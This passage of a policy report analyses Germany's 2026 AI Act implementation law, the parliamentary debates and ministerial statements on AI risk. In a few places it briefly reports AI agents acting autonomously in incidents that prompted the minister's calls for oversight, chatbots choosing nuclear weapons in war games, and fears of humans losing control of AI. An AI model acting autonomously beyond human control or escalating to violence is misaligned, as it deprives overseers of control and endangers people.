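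The Greens voted against the bill because they thought the supervisors were too weak and short of resources, responsibilities were unclear, and oversight was not truly independent. They also blamed the government for presenting the bill so late. Die Linke welcomed the overdue structures and supported the amendments, partly because civil society would have a say in the evaluation. It abstained on the bill because of UKIM.

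The plenary passed the amended bill and the resolution on 11 June, according to the official minutes (Bundestag, 2026). There was no roll-call vote, and the minutes give no breakdown by parliamentary group. In the same sitting, the Bundestag rejected two motions by Die Linke and a Green motion of October 2025 on the AI Act. In *Beschlussempfehlung* (Schulz, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), the committee had recommended rejecting the Green motion.

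The Bundesrat took up the law on 10 July, according to the Land Hamburg's *Abstimmverhalten des Landes Hamburg in der 1067. Sitzung des Bundesrates* (2026). *KI-Aufsicht in Deutschland* (Pappelbaum, 2026) reports that an attempt to call the mediation committee, in which both chambers look for a compromise, failed. It describes the outcome as the Bundesrat's consent. The law did not need that consent, as its opening formula in the Federal Law Gazette shows by mentioning only a decision by the Bundestag. The Länder could have delayed the law and forced another vote, but could not have blocked it for good. The law is dated 22 July, appeared in the Gazette on 28 July and took effect the next day.

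### The Bundesnetzagentur in office

On 29 July 2026 the Bundesnetzagentur (2026) announced that it had taken up its new role. As planned since 2024, it is the contact point and complaints office, and it acts as supervisor wherever the law names no other authority. It is also responsible for AI in radio equipment. Most high-risk duties have been postponed, so for now it can mainly enforce the bans and transparency duties.

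Its president, Klaus Müller, ran the federation of consumer organisations before moving to the agency in 2022. As president he also sits on UKIM. In the announcement he promised to protect safety and fundamental rights and to promote innovation, and called the agency "an enabler and point of contact for the whole AI ecosystem".

The agency could build on its existing AI Service Desk, which offers companies and public bodies guidance on the AI Act, including an online tool that gives a first estimate of a system's risk level. The sandbox had not yet been set up when the law took effect.

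The agency says the Länder may delegate the supervision of AI systems to it. In March, the Bundesrat had asked for a clause explicitly allowing this by treaty. The coalition's amendments contain no such clause, and the agency did not explain the legal basis in its announcement. A Land that wants to delegate supervision may therefore first have to settle a constitutional question.

The amendments raised the agency's estimated need from 43 to 45 posts. Schäfer, Hoppermann and colleagues (2026), in *Bericht des Haushaltsausschusses*, calculated that the changes would also cost €362,000 a year for staff and overheads, €200,000 a year in other running costs and a further €4 million between 2027 and 2030. These figures are estimates of what the agency needs, not a count of the staff who started work in July. The responsible ministries, chiefly the BMDS, have to find the posts and money in their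 own budgets, so the agency competes with the BMDS's other projects.

Business associations mostly welcomed the law. Bitkom's *Deutsche Umsetzung des AI Acts kommt* (2026) called it good news for companies that develop or use AI, because they now knew who was responsible for what. The internet industry association eco (2026) also supported the Bundesnetzagentur's central role but objected, as it had to the cabinet bill, that KoKIVO cannot give other authorities instructions.

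If a Land authority and the Bundesnetzagentur disagree about whether a type of software counts as high-risk, the new federal-state committee can discuss the case, but each authority decides for itself. The government's constitutional argument covers only the Länder, so it does not explain why KoKIVO cannot make binding decisions for BaFin, which is a federal authority like the Bundesnetzagentur.

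## What the people in charge said about AI risk

### Wildberger's speech of 20 March 2026

When Wildberger presented the KI-MIG to the Bundestag on 20 March 2026, he spent much of his speech on his view of AI in general. In *Zur Durchführung der EU-Verordnung über KI*, Wildberger (2026) called AI the most profound technology of our time. He said it differs from ordinary tools because it "reasons, plans, acts", and that the values people build into it determine whose interests it serves and whose power it strengthens. He saw this as a reason for Germany to develop its own AI. If the country regulated away every risk from the outset, he argued, others would set the standards and German values would have no influence on them.

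He cited a founder from Munich whose AI makes production up to 20 per cent more efficient. He said her first customer was an American company because the legal framework there was faster and easier to apply. This is weak evidence against the AI Act, because its high-risk duties did not yet apply in March 2026. If legal obstacles held her back at home, they came from other laws or from uncertainty about future rules.

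Wildberger named two worries of his own, jobs and education. He said AI already writes code, analyses contracts and controls processes faster than people do. He argued that because machines don't buy food or go on holiday, growth will not bring prosperity unless the gains reach people. He also worried that children who leave their thinking to chatbots could lose creativity, resilience and moral judgement. He did not mention criminals misusing AI or people losing control of it.

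Wildberger then said that safety was "no brake" but "our moat", a business term for an advantage that competitors can't easily copy. He expected trustworthy AI to sell well in health care, public administration and industry. That is plausible where the customer suffers if a system fails, as a hospital would, but less plausible where somebody else suffers, as when police choose software that wrongly identifies someone.

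### The rapporteurs and the committee chair

All five rapporteurs and Durz, the chair of the digital committee, spoke in the debate that followed. The Bundestag's *Stenografischer Bericht, 66. Sitzung* (2026) contains the full record.

Schulz (CDU/CSU) said that AI carried only one great danger, "leaving it to others". He predicted that half the people in the room would be vegetarians in four years, because AI would let them understand what pigs and cows were saying. But he also said that his home state, Berlin, suffered a cyberattack every two seconds, very often with the help of AI, and that the only defence was to have better AI than the attackers. He wanted more sandboxes, free of "tiresome" rules.

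Durz, also from the CDU/CSU, agreed that Germany talked too often about risks and that the greatest danger was being left behind. He supported European "guardrails" because he believed technology must serve people, but he thought the AI Act was not yet friendly enough to innovation.

Their coalition partner Wagner (SPD) put protection first. She argued that the only innovations to fail because of regulation would be those that did not serve people. Her main example was Collien Fernandes, an actress and television presenter. For years, fake accounts had spread manipulated pictures and videos of her, including pornographic deepfakes, which Fernandes called "virtual rape". Wagner wanted a ban on AI tools that make such images without consent, and harsh penalties for the perpetrators. She also cited a survey in which 80 per cent of respondents favoured compulsory checks of AI systems by independent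 bodies. The AI Act does not go that far, because providers themselves assess most systems with a listed high-risk use.

Jünger (AfD) saw the coalition's way of doing politics, not AI, as the risk to Germany. He said that AI systems were already in productive use in the United States and China while Germany discussed supervisory chambers. He also complained that the same authorities would decide what counts as high-risk, check compliance and punish violations. He exaggerated their role in deciding what counts as high-risk, since the AI Act itself lists the high-risk uses.

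Lenhard (Greens) read out good and bad headlines about AI: it can spot forest fires within minutes and detect diseases decades earlier, but a pupil was arrested after an AI system mistook a bag of crisps for a gun. She feared opaque decisions about job applications and loans, and a labour market that changes faster than people can retrain. She said politicians should neither cheer the technology nor demonise it.

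Lemke (Die Linke) raised the most concerns. She warned that biased training data could make software in welfare offices discriminate against the people least able to defend themselves. She argued that nobody could explain such a system's decisions, although citizens have a right not to be treated arbitrarily by the state. She also criticised police software from the American company Palantir, the use of artists' work without payment, the conditions of workers in Kenya who label training data, and AI's electricity use.

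Nobody in the debate argued that AI could cause a catastrophe or escape human control. Lenhard came close when she cited a headline that chatbots had resorted to nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of war games, but she did not discuss it further. Ralph Brinkhaus (CDU/CSU), the last speaker, said the hand axe, the wheel and the steam engine had all been tools that helped people, and asked whether people might now become the tools of AI. He used the question to defend regulation, though he would have preferred it to be worldwide.

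### Three opposition motions

The Greens had introduced their motion on trustworthy AI in October 2025, before the cabinet adopted the bill. They wanted the Bundesnetzagentur to have enough money and posts, and to fill the posts promptly once the law took effect. They also wanted to rule out AI that identifies people in public by their faces or other physical features, whether live or from recordings. They saw new risks in AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, and called for a review of whether existing laws protect consumers, data, IT security and fair competition against these risks.

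The CDU/CSU, SPD and AfD voted against the motion in committee, according to the Bundestag. The CDU/CSU only thanked the government for its work on the Digital Omnibus, the EU amendment to the AI Act. The SPD said the government's bill met the motion's central aims and that developments in Brussels had made the motion obsolete. The AfD saw the motion as an attempt to create more advisory boards for civil society. Die Linke abstained because a newer Green resolution contained most of the same demands.

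The SPD's reason is sound for naming authorities, which the bill did. It does not apply to the ban on biometric identification or to the public register of AI in government offices that the Greens called for again in June, and the KI-MIG contains neither.

Lemke presented two motions from Die Linke on 20 March. For the motion on the social risks of AI, she argued that the AI Act would remain toothless if companies only had to assess themselves and report on risks. She demanded real transparency about algorithms and training data. The other motion was about biometric recognition in public spaces. The AI Act largely bans police from identifying people there in real time, but allows them to search recordings afterwards under certain conditions. Die Linke wanted to ban those searches too.

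Schulz was the only coalition speaker who answered Die Linke directly. He said that whoever blocks AI blocks the medicine of the future and the defence of democracy, and that motions could not stop technological progress. This barely addressed the demand for transparency, which would not block AI, and he did not mention the biometric motion. The Bundestag rejected both motions on 11 June.

Germany had more freedom on biometrics than on training data. The AI Act expressly lets member states pass stricter laws on remote biometric identification, so the Bundestag could have banned such searches of recordings without waiting for the EU to act. Disclosure rules for every company that trains AI would have been harder to reconcile with the Act's aim of uniform rules across the EU.

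### Germany's position on the Digital Omnibus

While the Bundestag worked on the KI-MIG, the government was trying to change the AI Act itself. Wildberger told the Bundestag in March that the government absolutely wanted improvements at EU level and was pressing for them. Durz thanked him for his persistent negotiating, which had already brought relief for industry and smaller companies.

Jarzombek, Wildberger's parliamentary state secretary, listed the results on 12 June, according to the Bundestag's *Stenografischer Bericht, 84. Sitzung* (2026):

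- Concessions meant for very small companies now cover firms with up to 750 employees.
- Deadlines move back where the technical standards are not ready.
- The rules for machinery, which he called the heart of German industry, become much simpler.

Jarzombek also welcomed the ban on "nudifier" apps, which create fake nude pictures of real people. He was speaking for the ministry, and the other member states and the European Parliament also had a say in the amendment, so his list does not show how much Germany achieved alone.

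Lemke mainly criticized the delay to the rules for high-risk systems, saying such systems directly endanger lives. She argued that the delay would give the government time to introduce more of them, such as Palantir's software, before the strict rules applied. She also accused the government of wanting to let companies train AI on personal data without consent, though that idea was in a separate data protection proposal in the same EU package. Lenhard said the government was trying to weaken protection because the big technology companies' lobby wanted it.

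The case for a delay is good where companies would otherwise have to meet requirements before the technical standards for them exist. It is weaker for the state's own systems, and Lemke had a stronger argument on this point than the one she used. Under Article 111 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, high-risk systems already in use when the duties begin are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly. Public authorities have until August 2030 to bring theirs into line. A later start therefore also means that more systems count as already in use.

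The Omnibus loosened rules but also added a new protection, a ban on nudifier apps, which Wagner had called for in March. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026, as the European Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

### The debate of 12 June

The Bundestag discussed AI again on 12 June, the day after it passed the KI-MIG, because the AfD had introduced two motions on catching up with the United States and China. Schulz and Durz did not speak. Lenhard spent her speech attacking the AfD's positions on Russia, nuclear power and immigration. Jünger warned that Germany could become a "digital colony" that buys foreign products and gives up control of its data. Wagner warned that deepfake videos and phone calls, such as those in the American presidential campaign, are a danger to democracy.

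Brinkhaus went further than he had in March. He described a scenario he called not unrealistic, in which AI replaces well over half of human work within two decades. Germany's pensions, health insurance and much of its tax revenue depend on wages, so all of these would need a new basis. He also asked what would happen if only three companies, or two companies and two states, owned the knowledge about AI. He complained that politicians kept trying to optimise the present and neglected the future.

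Lemke raised a danger that had not come up in the first debate. Officials can refuse if a government gives them an inhumane task, she said, but AI systems carry it out. Replacing staff with AI would therefore make a state easier for its suppliers, or for fascists within it, to misuse. Her argument would hold even if the technology worked perfectly.

Holger Mann (SPD) made the clearest reference to the dangers of frontier AI, the most advanced models. He accused the AfD of ignoring warnings from Nobel laureates and from leading companies such as Anthropic, which he said were calling for a pause in development. He did not explain what they feared, nor did he propose a pause himself. Jarzombek announced that the government was setting up an AI Safety Institute to build expertise and get better at judging new models.

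### Wildberger from September to December 2026

Wildberger's tone changed after the summer. *Wildberger fordert globale KI-Behörde nach Vorbild der Atomaufsicht* (2026) reports that in early September he reacted to recent incidents with AI agents by calling for international oversight modelled on that of nuclear power. "The risks are real," he said. The International Atomic Energy Agency, the obvious model, has inspectors who check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. An equivalent for AI would need the United States and China to agree, since companies there develop most of the leading models. Later that month, in an interview described in rbb's *Bundesdigitalministerium* (2026), Jarzombek cautioned against hoping for simple solutions to the dangers of AI.

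By the end of September, Wildberger was warning of a growing number of incidents in which AI had acted autonomously, and demanding more safety from AI companies (*Wildberger fordert mehr Sicherheit von KI-Unternehmen*, 2026). This warning is much closer to the problem of losing control than anything in his March speech. At about the same time, he warned that Germany was becoming more dependent on American AI companies (*Minister fürchtet wachsende Abhängigkeit von außereuropäischer KI*, 2026). The two concerns are related, because a country that relies on foreign models has little say in how their developers make them safe.

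In October Wildberger called for a tax on revenue from AI, according to ntv's *Wildberger fordert Steuer auf KI-Umsätze* (2026). This would be one way of meeting his demand in March that the gains reach people. Jünger had objected in June that there would be nothing to tax if AI did not belong to European companies. A tax on revenue partly avoids this problem, since it can cover what foreign companies sell in Germany. In the same article, the economist Marcel Fratzscher, who wanted more state control, warned of a "threat to our existence".

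In November Wildberger was promoting AI again. Euronews' *KI-Land bis 2030* (2026) reports that he wanted Germany to become an "AI country" by 2030 and to take people along with it. At the government's digital summit in Berlin, he divided people into a "Team Yes", which included him, and a "Team No". According to Menhard's *Ein Digitalminister auf Mission* (2026), he put those who point to the risks of AI in the second group. If so, his own remarks in September would have put him there too. Kai Dittmann of the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a civil rights organisation, told Menhard that the summit had left too little room for questions such as privacy in dealings with public offices. Menhard's article is openly critical and quotes only a few of Wildberger's own words.

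In an interview on 1 December, Wildberger said he expected AI to boost growth strongly but also to make it harder for young people to start a career, and called this a task for a generation (Rhein-Zeitung's *Wildberger erwartet kräftigen Wachstumsschub durch KI*, 2026).

### What a German authority can do about these risks

Many of the risks that politicians named lie outside the powers of the authorities they were creating.

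| Risk | Raised by | Powers of German AI authorities |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair decisions on jobs, loans or benefits | Lenhard, Lemke | Can order corrections under the high-risk rules, but only from 2 December 2027 |
| Biometric surveillance | Lemke, the Greens' motion | Can enforce the limits on live identification, but can't forbid searches of recordings that the law allows |
| Sexual deepfakes | Wagner, Lenhard | Can act against companies that offer nudifier apps; punishing the people who make the images is a matter for the criminal courts |
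| Political deepfakes | Wagner | Can enforce the duty to label them |
| Cyberattacks using AI | Schulz | None against the attackers, whom the police pursue under other laws |
| Job losses | Wildberger, Lenhard, Brinkhaus | None |
| Children relying on chatbots | Wildberger | Can act only if an app breaks a specific rule, such as the ban on harmful manipulation |
| Dependence on American companies | Wildberger, Jünger | None |
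| AI agents acting on their own | Wildberger, the Greens' motion | Can check some individual systems, but the EU's AI Office supervises the large models behind them |

Little German law therefore supports Wildberger's demand that AI companies do more for safety. The planned AI Safety Institute could help the government recognise a dangerous model, but Jarzombek did not say it would have any power to stop one. Germany would have to take the institute's findings to the AI Office, or persuade other governments to create the international oversight that Wildberger wants.
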